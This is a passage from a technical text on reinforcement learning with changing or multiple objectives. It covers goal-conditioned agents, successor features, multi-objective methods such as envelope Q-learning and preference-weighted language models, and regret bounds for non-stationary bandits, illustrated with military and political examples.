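No reward appears in these formulas, but a person still chooses which part of the state counts as the goal, such as the position of the robot or of a ball. The evaluation also needs a test of success. Swaminathan and colleagues compared the standard contrastive method with their own on nine simulated tasks, reporting how often the robot entered the goal region at least once and how long it spent there. On one task, in which an arm pushes a cylinder, a version of their method that always headed for the final goal reached it in 69 per cent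 of episodes, against 48 per cent for a version that practised on intermediate targets. But the version with intermediate targets spent more time at the goal, 281 steps out of 1,000 against 247. Which version is better on this task depends on whether the aim is to get to the goal once or to stay there, and "reach the goal" could mean either.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Many recent results come from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of test environments. It has eight types of environment, including mazes for simulated robots, robot arms that move cubes, and a drawing task, and it provides 85 sets of recorded behaviour. The agent learns *offline*, from the recordings alone and without rewards. Its training objective is to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. Each task then tests the agent on five fixed pairs of a starting state and a goal.

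Some of these goals require the agent to combine pieces of different recordings. For instance, it may have to move two cubes, one after the other, when each recording shows only one move. Park and colleagues set the difficulty so that each type of task included at least one task on which the best method of the time succeeded in only 20 to 30 per cent of attempts.

Treating an entire state as the goal avoids having to decide which parts matter, but a robot that puts a cube in the right place still fails if its arm is at the wrong angle. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, therefore give the agent a second input, a *query* that marks each part of the state with a 1 if it counts and a 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a state lists the cube's two coordinates, the gripper's opening and the arm's angle. If the reference state is (2, 3, 1, 90) and the robot reaches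 (2, 3, 0, 40), it succeeds under the query (1, 1, 0, 0) but fails under (1, 1, 1, 1). During training, the program draws many queries and relabels past steps accordingly.

On the manipulation tasks, average success rose from 24.5 per cent with complete states as goals to 55.0 per cent with queries. Agents trained from the start on only the coordinates in the official test reached 60.6 per cent, but someone had to choose those coordinates in advance. In a simple maze, where the state is little more than a position, all three approaches scored about 47 per cent. A single trained network could also handle several queries, though it had trouble when the query covered both the position and orientation of the cube.

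The user can now choose, after training, which parts of the world have to match the goal. This is closer to what people usually want. For example, a general ordered to retake a town need not return every truck to its prewar position. But a query can select only variables already in the state, and the same distance measure applies to every query.

Matthews and colleagues use goals that are conditions a program can check from what the player sees, rather than target states. They adapted Craftax, a computer game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures in a newly generated world each time, and wrote 512 goals for it. These include holding exactly five pieces of wood, standing next to a furnace and reaching the fifth level of the dungeon. One state can satisfy several goals at once, which the usual form of relabelling does not allow for.

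LEO (Learning Everything all at Once) learns about all 512 goals from every step. Its network takes in only the state and outputs a table of values, with an entry for each pair of action and goal, so one update covers all the goals. On the same hardware, LEO was 34 per cent slower than learning about a single goal at a time. Copying each step 512 times, with a different goal for each copy, was 264 times slower than LEO.

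LEO did better than earlier methods on many hard goals but worse on some easy ones, probably because its network has to spread its computation over goals other than the current one. Matthews and colleagues therefore combined it with a conventional goal-conditioned network, which can devote its computation to the current goal. LEO learns roughly how to reach a goal from the times the agent reached it by accident. It then guides the agent to the goal, and the conventional network learns from these successes how to reach it well.

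The results are still very uneven. After a billion steps, one version of the combined method could collect a piece of wood almost every time, coal 57 per cent of the time and iron only 1 per cent of the time. Its success rate rounded to zero for more than 200 of the 512 goals, though another version had a higher average. A policy that accepts a goal as input may therefore still fail to achieve it, even when the goal is clear and the computer can check it.

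In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether the networks fail because they receive the goal in an unhelpful form. A goal in a maze may be close in a straight line but far away on foot, so they described each goal in OGBench mazes by its exact walking distances from many points. In six of nine comparisons with a learned description, there was no detectable difference in success. The exact description was better in two of the others and worse in one. Adding noise until distant goals came out in the wrong order also changed little.

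Improving the description of the agent's own position had a much larger effect. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, it raised success from 32 to 84 per cent without giving the robot a map. The finding covers offline navigation from numerical states, so it may not carry over to goals given as pictures or words. Swaminathan and colleagues obtained large gains by changing how the policy receives the goal, from 4 to 55 per cent on one pushing task. However, their agents learned by experimenting, and the new input gave the goal's direction and distance from the agent's present state. The two results are therefore compatible, because the networks may have lacked a good description of the agent's position relative to the goal more than a good description of the goal itself.

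### Agents prepared for rewards named later

A goal of the form "reach this state" leaves out most of what an objective can contain, such as losses incurred before reaching the state. Other methods prepare an agent for reward functions that it receives only after it has gathered its experience.

In *reward-free exploration*, the agent first explores without any reward, trying to see enough of the environment to prepare for any reward it might be given. It then receives a reward and has to compute a good policy from the data it already has. Chi Jin and colleagues proved in 2020 that, in an environment with a finite number of states and no further structure, the number of exploratory episodes has to grow roughly with the square of the number of states. For one reward known in advance, it grows only in proportion to the number of states. The agent needs the extra episodes because, to serve every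 possible reward, it has to learn fairly accurately where each action leads from each state, including states that a single reward might have let it ignore. However, Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues showed in 2022 that reward-free learning is no harder than learning for a reward known in advance in *linear* MDPs, where a list of known features determines both the transitions and the rewards.

*Successor features* also rely on a list of features. The designer chooses the things that rewards might depend on, and the agent learns, for each of its policies, the total of each feature that it can expect to collect. If $\varphi$ is the list of features at a single step, the successor features of policy $\pi$ are

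$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \varphi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

When a reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w$, the value of the policy is the sum of its feature totals $\psi^{\pi}$ with the same weights, $w \cdot \psi^{\pi}$. Evaluating the policy for new weights therefore requires no further learning about the environment.

Suppose a relief force has two policies. The features are kilometres of road cleared and villages supplied. The expected totals are (3, 0) under policy A and (1, 4) under policy B.

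| Policy | Expected totals | Value with weights (1, 0) | Value with weights (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | (1, 4) | 1 | 4.5 |

When only the road counts, A is better by 3 to 1. If the government halves the weight on the road and gives the villages a weight of 1, B is better by 4.5 to 1.5. The agent can switch with four multiplications and two additions. In general, A is better only when a kilometre of road counts for more than twice as much as a village.

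A stored list of policies may not contain the best one for the new weights. A third policy with totals of (2.5, 3) would be worth 5.5 with weights of (1, 1), compared with 3 for A and 5 for B, but an agent that had learned only A and B couldn't select it. *Generalised policy improvement* partly makes up for this. In each state, the agent predicts the return from taking each action and then following each stored policy, and takes the action with the highest prediction. If the predictions are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best stored policy and may be better, since the agent can follow A in some states and B in others.

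*Forward-backward representations* avoid the need for a hand-written list of features. The agent learns two functions, $F$ and $B$, whose product $F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')$ estimates how much time it will spend in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $z$, where $z$ is a list of numbers that labels one policy in a family. When someone specifies a reward, the agent multiplies $B$ for each state in a sample by that state's reward, averages the results to get $z$, and follows the corresponding policy. It can do this for any reward, but the quality of the policy depends on how well $F$ and $B$ capture the environment, and someone must still be able to assign a reward to each sampled state.

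*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) takes a more limited approach. Its agent gathers experience under one main reward but stores that reward's components, such as forward speed and energy use, separately. Training then applies hindsight relabelling to the reward function. The program recombines the components with different weights, recalculates the reward of old steps, and gives the network the weights in use as input. About half the updates use the main reward. In one version, the other updates multiply each of the main reward's weights by a random factor between a quarter and four.

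Nauman and colleagues mainly wanted to improve performance on the main reward, and it rose by about 10 per cent across 23 simulated control tasks. The alternative rewards least like the main one tended to help most. The trained agents could also follow new reward weights without further training (*zero-shot*). In three tests, the experimenters varied the speed requested of a simulated cheetah, the height requested of a hopper and the effort requested of a humanoid. On these altered objectives, agents trained on a single reward scored 0.26 on average, while reward-conditioned agents scored 0.58. Average scores fell as the requested objective moved further from the main reward, because the agent had less experience of the relevant states.

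In a comparison limited to 500,000 steps of interaction, successor features and forward-backward representations did substantially worse than the reward-conditioned agent. Forward-backward methods usually learn from much larger datasets, so this comparison does not show which approach is best when data is plentiful. The result is consistent with the theory that preparing for every reward takes more data than preparing for rewards near a known one.

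### What the user has to be able to ask for

Each of these methods accepts only the kinds of goal that its designer provided for. A goal-conditioned robot accepts coordinates, LEO accepts an entry from a finite list, and successor features accept weights on a list of features. Richard Nixon's promise of "peace with honour" in Vietnam was not stated in any of these forms. If honour is missing from the list of features, no choice of weights will make the program take it into account.

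People can put almost any goal into words, and Xiao and colleagues' robots take written instructions, such as opening the bottom drawer. But every training episode still ended with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and somebody had to define success for each instruction. The robots also generalised imperfectly to new tasks. When their training covered a tenth of a set of 90 tasks, they succeeded in 24.4 per cent of attempts at the rest. XLand, a DeepMind project, widens the range of practice by generating goals automatically, and other agents choose their own goals, but training on these goals also requires some way to tell success from failure.

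Some goals can be tested, but too slowly for training. Anyone could check in ten years whether a ceasefire still holds, but relabelling needs an answer for millions of stored steps, each within a fraction of a second. A designer would have to replace the real test with a simulation or a shorter-term proxy, and the agent would learn to satisfy the replacement.

The environment also has to keep behaving the same way after training. Policy A's three kilometres of road may depend on a bridge. If the enemy destroys the bridge, the stored total is wrong under every set of weights, and the agent has to relearn the environment even though the objective hasn't changed.

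In a conflict, the goal can change how the environment behaves. In January 1943, Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. Historians still disagree about whether this strengthened German resistance. If it did, a program that relabelled the later battles with a more limited goal would learn from events that would not have occurred under that goal. An agent could still take the goal as an input, but it would need separate experience of how the enemy responds to each declared goal. Keeping the goal secret avoids this problem only as long as the enemy cannot guess it from the agent's behaviour.

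Even when these methods work, somebody has to supply the goal or the weights. If the members of a cabinet disagree about the value of a kilometre of road, they can obtain a good policy for each minister's weights and find out where their disagreement changes which policy is best. Between the relief force's two policies, every minister who values a kilometre at less than two villages will recommend B, whatever else they disagree about. If some ministers value it at more than two villages and others at less, the cabinet still has to choose which policy the program will carry out.

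## Several objectives with no agreed trade-off

In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the designer keeps the objectives separate during training so that people can compare what is achievable before agreeing on a trade-off. Designers usually combine the objectives into a single reward instead, which Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues argue in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) leaves a political decision to engineers. For example, an engineer might combine flood risk, irrigation and hydropower into one reward for operating a reservoir, then adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer has then guessed what the government wants and seen only a few of the possible results. Hayes and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers working on clutch control tried several ways of combining speed and smoothness, and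 found better policies than an earlier team had found with a single reward.

The formal change is small. Rewards are vectors, so returns and values are vectors too.

Suppose an aid agency has one truck to supply two towns, and each episode lasts a week. The truck delivers 10 loads if it serves only one town, but if it serves both, it loses time driving between them and delivers 4 loads to each. The policies North, South and Shared are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with the northern town's loads listed first.

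One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Shared dominates a policy worth (4, 3), for example, so the agency can discard that policy without deciding how much each town matters. (DeepMind's XLand project uses the same test to compare agents across many games.) None of North, South and Shared dominates another, so if the truck has no other policies, these three form the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. Dominance leaves them unranked, so nobody has to accept the completeness axiom yet.

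To choose one of them, the agency needs a *utility function*, which turns the vector into a single number. This step is called *scalarisation*, and its simplest form is a weighted sum. If the northern town has weight $w$ and the southern town $1-w$, North is worth $10w$, South is worth $10(1-w)$ and Shared is worth 4. At least one of North and South is always worth 5 or more, so no weighting selects Shared. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon discuss a delivery company that does not want to neglect either of its two clients, so it takes the smaller of the two numbers as its utility. By that standard, North and South are worth 0 and Shared is worth 4, so Shared is the best choice.

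### Fair on average or fair every week

The agency could also toss a coin every Monday to choose between North and South. Over many weeks, each town would receive an average of 5 loads a week, more than it would receive under Shared. But each week, one town would receive nothing.

| Plan | Average loads | Smaller of the two averages | Average of each week's smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
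| South | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The criteria in the last two columns apply the same utility function, $u$, at different stages. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector of returns from one episode, the *scalarised expected returns* (SER) criterion applies $u$ to the average return vector and maximises $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$. The *expected scalarised returns* (ESR) criterion applies $u$ to each episode's returns before averaging and maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$. The two are always equal when $u$ is a weighted sum, but with other utility functions they can have different optimal policies.

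Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose employer is flexible, who can make up for a late day with an early one, so the average matters. But a commuter who is fined for each late arrival has to care about every day. Similarly, the coin toss suits towns with storehouses, but not towns that go hungry in a week without deliveries. A government fights a particular war only once, so a plan that would balance its aims on average over many such wars may be of little use to it.

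The choice of criterion also affects which policies are on the front. If the agency cares about averages and allows lotteries, the coin toss dominates Shared, so Shared is no longer on the front. Deschamps and colleagues describe policies on the front that no weighting selects, whereas Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2023 proof that weighted sums can reach every point on it. These claims are compatible because the proof concerns average returns when policies may randomise. Even then, equal weights give North, South and every lottery between them a value of 5, so the weights do not determine which lottery to use.

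### One policy or a set of policies

The right algorithm depends on whether anyone knows the utility function before training. Hayes and colleagues describe what an agent has to learn in each case.

| Utility function | If known before training | If unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One policy | A best policy for every weighting |
| Other increasing function, no lotteries | One policy, which may depend on past rewards | The Pareto front, including policies that depend on past rewards |
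| Other increasing function, lotteries allowed | One lottery over policies | A best policy for every weighting, from which to build lotteries |

The bottom row applies when only averages count. A *convex coverage set* is a set that contains a best policy for every weighting. For the truck, it contains North and South but not Shared.

If the objectives are combined in a weighted sum with known weights, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. A utility such as the smaller of two totals is harder to learn, even when everyone agrees on it, because the agent has to keep track of both totals so far.

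Chance causes a further difficulty when a policy is judged by its average results over many runs. Whether a risk in one situation is acceptable may then depend on what the policy would do in situations that did not arise in the current run, and an agent that decides step by step doesn't take those into account. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment in which a Q-learning agent had to keep one objective above a threshold. During training, the agent frequently switched between policies instead of settling on one.

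If nobody knows the weights in advance, the simplest approach is to train a separate policy for each of many weightings. The alternative is a *preference-conditioned policy*, $\pi(a \mid s, w)$, a single network that takes the weights as input, as a goal-conditioned policy takes a goal.

### Envelope Q-learning

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, developed an influential method of this kind. For each state $s$, action $a$ and list of weights $\omega$, their network estimates a vector of returns, $Q(s,a,\omega)$. After a step that brings reward vector $r$ and leads to state $s'$, an ordinary weight-conditioned learner finds the best next action according to its estimates for $\omega$. Envelope Q-learning also searches the estimates that the network has learned for other weights, $\omega'$. The target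 for the update is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*, \omega^*), \qquad (a^*, \omega^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\omega'} \; \omega^{\top} Q(s', a', \omega').$$

The weights $\omega$ still score every candidate, while $\omega'$ only widens the choice of candidates.

Suppose the truck has just delivered a load to the north, so $r = (1, 0)$, and the agent is training for the weights (0.8, 0.2). For these weights, the network currently predicts (3, 3) for the rest of the week, which is worth 3. For the weights (0.9, 0.1), it has already learned to head north every time and predicts (9, 0), which is worth 7.2 at (0.8, 0.2). Without discounting, the ordinary target is (4, 3), but the envelope target is (10, 0). What the agent learns for one weighting therefore helps it with others.

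In practice, the program searches a random sample of weightings and reuses each stored step with many weightings, much as hindsight relabelling reuses a step with many goals. Yang and colleagues proved that repeated updates, if calculated exactly, converge to the best achievable utility for every weighting.

They tested envelope Q-learning on four tasks. In the first, a submarine looked for treasure on a grid, trading value against time. In the second, each path through a tree of left and right turns ended at a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients. The third was a dialogue system that took restaurant bookings, where users might care more about success or about brevity. The fourth was a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, including coins and survival. On the tree with 64 fruits, envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 for finding the optimal policies, where 1 is perfect, against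 0.914 for an ordinary weight-conditioned network. Its average utility was also higher, at 2.65 against 2.38 in the dialogues and 321 against 163 in Mario, though the Mario scores varied widely between runs. Both methods did worse when the tree grew from 32 to 128 fruits.

These tasks suited weighted sums. Every fruit was best under some weighting, and Yang and colleagues made sure the treasure front was convex. Neither task contained a policy like Shared, which the algorithm is not designed to find.

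The trained agent could also estimate hidden weights from its scores on a new task. After 15 episodes in which only protein counted, it put a weight of 0.96 on protein. In Mario, after 100 episodes, it gave the largest weight to the right objective in just three of five tests. When only defeating enemies counted, it put 0.39 on coins and 0.23 on enemies.

### Faster coverage of the weights

Chen and colleagues combined preference conditioning with forward-backward representations, which prepare an agent for rewards specified later. The forward-backward method did poorly by itself, probably because it explored for rewards nobody would request. They therefore made the agent explore with policies suited to randomly chosen weights on the objectives. The program computes each policy from a small random batch of past steps. This adds some variation, so the agent also practises for rewards slightly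 different from the weighted sums.

The method had a higher average utility than ten others on five of six simulated robot tasks, which had between two and five objectives. Each method trained for three million steps. On the task with five objectives, a humanoid robot, it scored about 1,110, and the next best method scored 720. On a two-legged walker, its single network matched or beat 21 policies that were each trained separately for one weighting of the objectives and needed 63 million steps in total.

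Envelope Q-learning, the older algorithm, is still competitive on small problems. When Chen and colleagues retested it, its average utility was slightly higher than their own method's on both the treasure task (6.53 against 6.43) and the fruit tree (5.07 against 5.01, out of a possible 5.08).

After training on speed and energy use, a one-legged robot received a third objective, jump height, and scored 1,770 without further practice. An agent trained on all three objectives from the start scored 2,360. A government that forgot an objective might therefore not have to start again, provided a program could compute the new objective from the recorded states.

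Chen and colleagues also ran the method with a non-linear utility function, but they applied the function to the reward at each step, not to the total. This would not work in the truck example, because each delivery is worth (1, 0) or (0, 1). The smaller number is 0 either way, so every policy would score 0.

### Trade-offs in language models

Chatbot developers have a similar problem, because the most helpful answer may also be harmful, and users want different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate reward model scores the finished response for each quality, and the scores form a reward vector.

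Training a separate language model for every weighting takes a great deal of computation. Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants. *Projection Optimization* (2025) instead combines the models' probabilities for a response, raising each to the power of its objective's weight and multiplying the results. If two models give a response probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, equal weights of 0.5 produce a score of 0.2, which the method then rescales against the scores of other responses. A response therefore remains unlikely if one model gives it a probability near zero.

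Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use a single model and write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The designer must still decide which weightings the model practises. Lee and colleagues found that practising mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same choice made the front collapse, and practising near the extremes restored it. Their method therefore adjusts the distribution of weightings, $p$, during training:

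$$\max_{\theta}\, \min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[\, w^{\top} \mathbf{J}(\pi_\theta) \,\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{J}$ is the vector of expected rewards and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The program keeps shifting $p$ towards the weightings with the lowest scores, so the model trains more on those. In tests with two or three objectives, the method produced the best front on most tasks. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as long as the fastest competing method and about a tenth as long as training a separate model for each weighting. However, a weighting may score low because the objectives conflict more there, rather than because training has neglected it.

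The severity of a trade-off also depends on the method. *Beyond Compromise* (2026), which trained models for harmlessness, humour and helpfulness together, found that rival methods often performed much worse when they traded humour against harmlessness. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) traces part of the conflict to training questions that involve only one quality. Rewriting these questions to involve several improved individual qualities by 5 to 12.4 per cent when the model learned the qualities one after another, and raised the average reward by 4.6 per cent when it learned them together.

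If a new method improves every objective at once, the old policies were not on the true Pareto front, and the apparent conflict of values came partly from their lack of skill. Similarly, a general who claims that a faster advance must mean more deaths may be partly mistaking a lack of skill for an unavoidable trade-off.

Another approach replaces weights with minimum requirements. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the view that helpfulness and harmlessness have "no natural scalarization". Its method maximises one main objective while keeping the others above set levels. With language models of 1.3 billion parameters, the results dominated those of the methods it was compared with. Churchill tried something similar in May 1944, when he asked for the railway bombing to kill no more than 10,000 French civilians. A limit can be easier to discuss than an exchange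 rate, but somebody still has to set it and decide whether it applies on average. If the agency requires 3 loads for the south and otherwise favours the north, Shared is the only one of its three policies that qualifies. If the requirement applies on average, a lottery that picks North 70 per cent of the time also qualifies, yielding (7, 3), and is better for the north than Shared.

### How the front grows

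Dominance becomes less useful as objectives are added, because a plan that scores worse than another on nine objectives is not dominated by it if it scores better on the tenth. The table shows how many of 1,000 plans are undominated on average when each plan's scores are random and independent across objectives. It also shows how many weightings are possible when the weights add up to 1 and vary in steps of 0.05.

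| Objectives | Undominated plans out of 1,000 | Weightings in steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 21 |
| 3 | 29 | 231 |
| 4 | 76 | 1,771 |
| 5 | 157 | 10,626 |

Training a separate policy for each of more than 10,000 weightings of five objectives would take about 32 billion steps, at three million steps per weighting. One method in Chen and colleagues' comparison runs 6 training tasks in parallel for two objectives, 15 for three and 35 for five. But with five objectives, 35 evenly spaced weightings let each weight vary only in steps of a third. A preference-conditioned network, which takes the weighting as an input, avoids separate training but has to represent the behaviours for all the weightings.

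Hayes and colleagues cite a study of seventeen objectives for buying a tank. With seventeen independent objectives, dominance would eliminate fewer than 8 of the 1,000 random plans on average, leaving more than 990 for the buyer to consider. Real objectives are not independent, so the front is smaller where they tend to improve together, as speed and range might, and larger where they conflict.

### Who chooses from the front

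Current methods can find much of the front before anyone agrees on weights, provided there are only two or three objectives and a computer can measure them and simulate the environment. They do this best when weighted sums are adequate. With a good enough simulator of the 1944 campaign, Churchill and Eisenhower could have compared plans by days of German delay and French deaths and ruled out every plan that was worse than another on both, but they would still have had to choose among the rest.

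Some researchers choose a policy by treating the objectives as voters or bargainers. Hayes and colleagues reject this because objectives are not agents. Saving time and saving lives may differ greatly in importance, and a rule that treats them as two voters can't account for this. Voting and bargaining make more sense when the objectives represent the interests of different people, as they do for the two towns.

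Even then, the result depends on the rule. If 6,000 people live in the northern town and 4,000 in the southern one, and everyone votes for their own supplies, North wins. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximises the product of each side's gain over having no agreement. If both towns would otherwise get nothing, Shared has a product of 16, while North and South have 0. If the towns accept lotteries and care only about averages, the coin toss has a higher product, 25. But if the northern town controls the depot and could take 4 loads without an agreement, the rule selects the lottery worth (7, 3). The northern town gets more because it needs the agreement less, and the towns may well disagree about whether that should count.

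## Objectives that change during learning

A network that takes the goal or the weights as an input can follow a new objective as soon as somebody announces it, but many objectives change without an announcement. Suppose a program chooses a political party's message each day and learns from the donations that come in. If voters start to care less about taxes and more about hospitals, the program has to infer the change from donations that rise and fall for many other reasons. By the time the evidence is clear, it has used the wrong message for days.

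This is mainly a problem of speed, and mathematicians have worked out how fast any learner can be. A harder problem arises if the messages change what voters care about. Somebody then has to decide whether the program should serve what voters cared about before the messages or what they care about now, and faster learning doesn't help with that decision.

### Measuring change and loss

The simplest setting is a *bandit* problem, which has no states. In each round, the agent picks one of several options and receives a noisy reward, here between 0 and 1. Let $\mu_t(a)$ be the average reward of option $a$ in round $t$. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, cap the total change over $T$ rounds at a *variation budget*, $B$. For a plain list of options, the cap is

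$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_a |\mu_{t+1}(a) - \mu_t(a)| \le B.$$

If the average reward of the hospital message rises by 0.02 a day for ten days while that of the tax message stays the same, the change uses 0.2 of the budget, the same amount as a sudden jump of 0.2.

*Dynamic regret* is the reward that the agent loses compared with always choosing the best option of the moment:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\max_a \mu_t(a) - \mu_t(a_t)\Big].$$

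An older measure, static regret, compares the agent with the best single option over the whole period. Suppose the tax message earns 0.6 a day for 500 days and then 0.4 a day for another 500, while the hospital message earns 0.4 and then 0.6. A program that always uses the tax message earns 500. Always using the hospital message would also earn 500, so the program's static regret is 0. Switching to the hospital message after day 500 would have earned 600, so the program's dynamic regret is 100.

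### How much loss no learner can avoid

Cheung and colleagues prove a lower bound on dynamic regret by dividing time into blocks. A sketch of the argument needs only two options and some noise.

Divide the $T$ rounds into blocks of $n$ rounds. At the start of each block, chance decides which option is better, and the gap between them is $\epsilon$. Because the rewards are noisy, a learner needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds to find out which is better. Now set $\epsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$. The block then ends at about the time when the learner could have known, so the learner picks the worse option in a sizeable share of the rounds. It loses about $n\epsilon = \sqrt{n}$ in each block. There are $T/n$ blocks, so the total loss is about

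$$\frac{T}{n}\cdot\sqrt{n} = \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Shorter blocks cause more loss, but they also use more of the budget. Each new block changes the rewards by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which makes the total change about $T/n^{3/2}$. This equals $B$ when $n = (T/B)^{2/3}$, and the loss is then of order

$$B^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

No algorithm can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. Dividing by $T$ gives a loss per round of about $(B/T)^{1/3}$, which depends only on the average amount of change per round. The table leaves out the constant.

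| Rounds, $T$ | Total change, $B$ | Block length, $n$ | Gap between options | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a fixed budget of 1, the loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the number of rounds grows from a thousand to a million, because the same total change is spread over more rounds. In the last row, the rewards drift by 0.001 a round, so the budget grows with the number of rounds and the loss stays near 0.1 however long the agent learns. The drift would have to be eight times slower to halve the loss.

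AlphaZero had a variation budget of zero because the value of a checkmate never changed. Political objectives, by contrast, change over time and offer few rounds to learn from. With a budget of 1, twenty rounds of peace talks give a loss of about 0.37 per round, where 1 is the most a round can be worth.

A learner can handle a few abrupt changes in rewards more easily than constant drift. While rewards stay constant, a good learner loses about the square root of the number of rounds. If there are $k$ such periods of equal length, the total loss over $T$ rounds is about $k\sqrt{T/k} = \sqrt{kT}$. American aims in the Korean War went through roughly three phases in a year. Three phases over a thousand rounds would mean a loss of about 0.05 a round, although a real war does not offer a thousand comparable rounds.

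### Learners that discard old evidence

An agent can come close to the limit by discarding old evidence at the right rate. Cheung and colleagues use a *sliding window*, where the agent estimates rewards in each round from only the last $w$ rounds. It then adds a margin to each estimate, larger for options with less evidence in the window, and picks the option with the highest sum. The margin makes the agent return to options it has neglected.

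The loss is at most of order

$$wB + \frac{T}{\sqrt{w}},$$

leaving out logarithms and the number of features on which the rewards depend. The first term comes from stale evidence and the second from noise. With a million rounds and a budget of 1, they compare as follows.

| Window, $w$ | Loss from stale evidence | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
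| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A window of 100 rounds is too short to average out the noise, and an agent that uses all its past data may be wrong throughout. The best window is $(T/B)^{2/3}$ rounds, the same length as the blocks in the lower bound, and its loss is of the same order as that bound.

Choosing that window requires knowing the budget, which is rarely possible. Cheung and colleagues therefore use a second bandit algorithm to choose the window for the first. It divides time into blocks, picks a window length for each block, and treats the reward collected in the block as the reward for that length, so it gradually favours the lengths that earn more reward. The loss is guaranteed to be at most of order $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. For a million rounds and a budget of 1, that is about 0.03 a round, compared with 0.01 when the budget is known.

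*Restarts* are a cruder way to forget. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, apply them to MDPs in which both the reward function and the effects of actions may change. Their agent keeps a value for each action in each state, and at scheduled times it wipes these values and starts again. Between restarts, one version adds a bonus to its estimates to cover the change that may have occurred, so that it doesn't dismiss an action that has improved. Mao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a dynamic regret below the order of

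$$S^{1/3} A^{1/3} B^{1/3} H^{2/3} T^{2/3},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $T$ the total number of steps. The best version of their own method exceeds this only by a factor of $H^{1/3}$ and some logarithms.

The dependence on $B$ and $T$ is the same as for bandits, but with 1,000 states, 10 actions and episodes of 10 steps, the other factors multiply the loss by 100. To keep the loss near 0.1 a step, the change would have to be about a billionth per step instead of a thousandth. In practice, neural networks do better by treating similar states alike, which the bound doesn't take into account.

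Mao and colleagues also offer a version for unknown budgets, which restarts at two levels and has a somewhat weaker guarantee. They report that, when rewards are noisy, a method by Wei and Luo (2021) keeps the $T^{2/3}$ rate without knowing the budget, but it has to run many copies of the learning algorithm and switch between them.

*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that perfectly accurate measurements shrink the problem but don't remove it, because an option can improve while the agent isn't trying it. With $A$ options, no noise and a budget $B$ of at least 1, the unavoidable loss over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{ABT}$. For two options that drift by 0.001 a round, this is about 0.04 a round, and again more time doesn't reduce it. Not knowing the budget increases the loss in this noiseless case. An agent with a guarantee that nothing will change can try each option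 once and stick to the best, while an agent without the guarantee has to keep checking the others.

### Learning from comparisons

Voters and ministers often find it easier to compare two options than to score them. In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner picks two options each round and observes only which one wins. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) studies the case where preferences change, and its results depend on how the best option is defined.

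A *Condorcet winner* wins at least half its comparisons with every other option. The *Borda winner* has the highest chance of beating an option drawn at random. The two winners can differ. Suppose that, of three peace plans, A beats both B and C in 51 per cent of comparisons, and B always beats C. Plan A is the Condorcet winner. If a plan's comparison with itself counts as half a win, A's chance of beating a randomly drawn plan is about 0.51 and B's is about 0.66, so B is the Borda winner.

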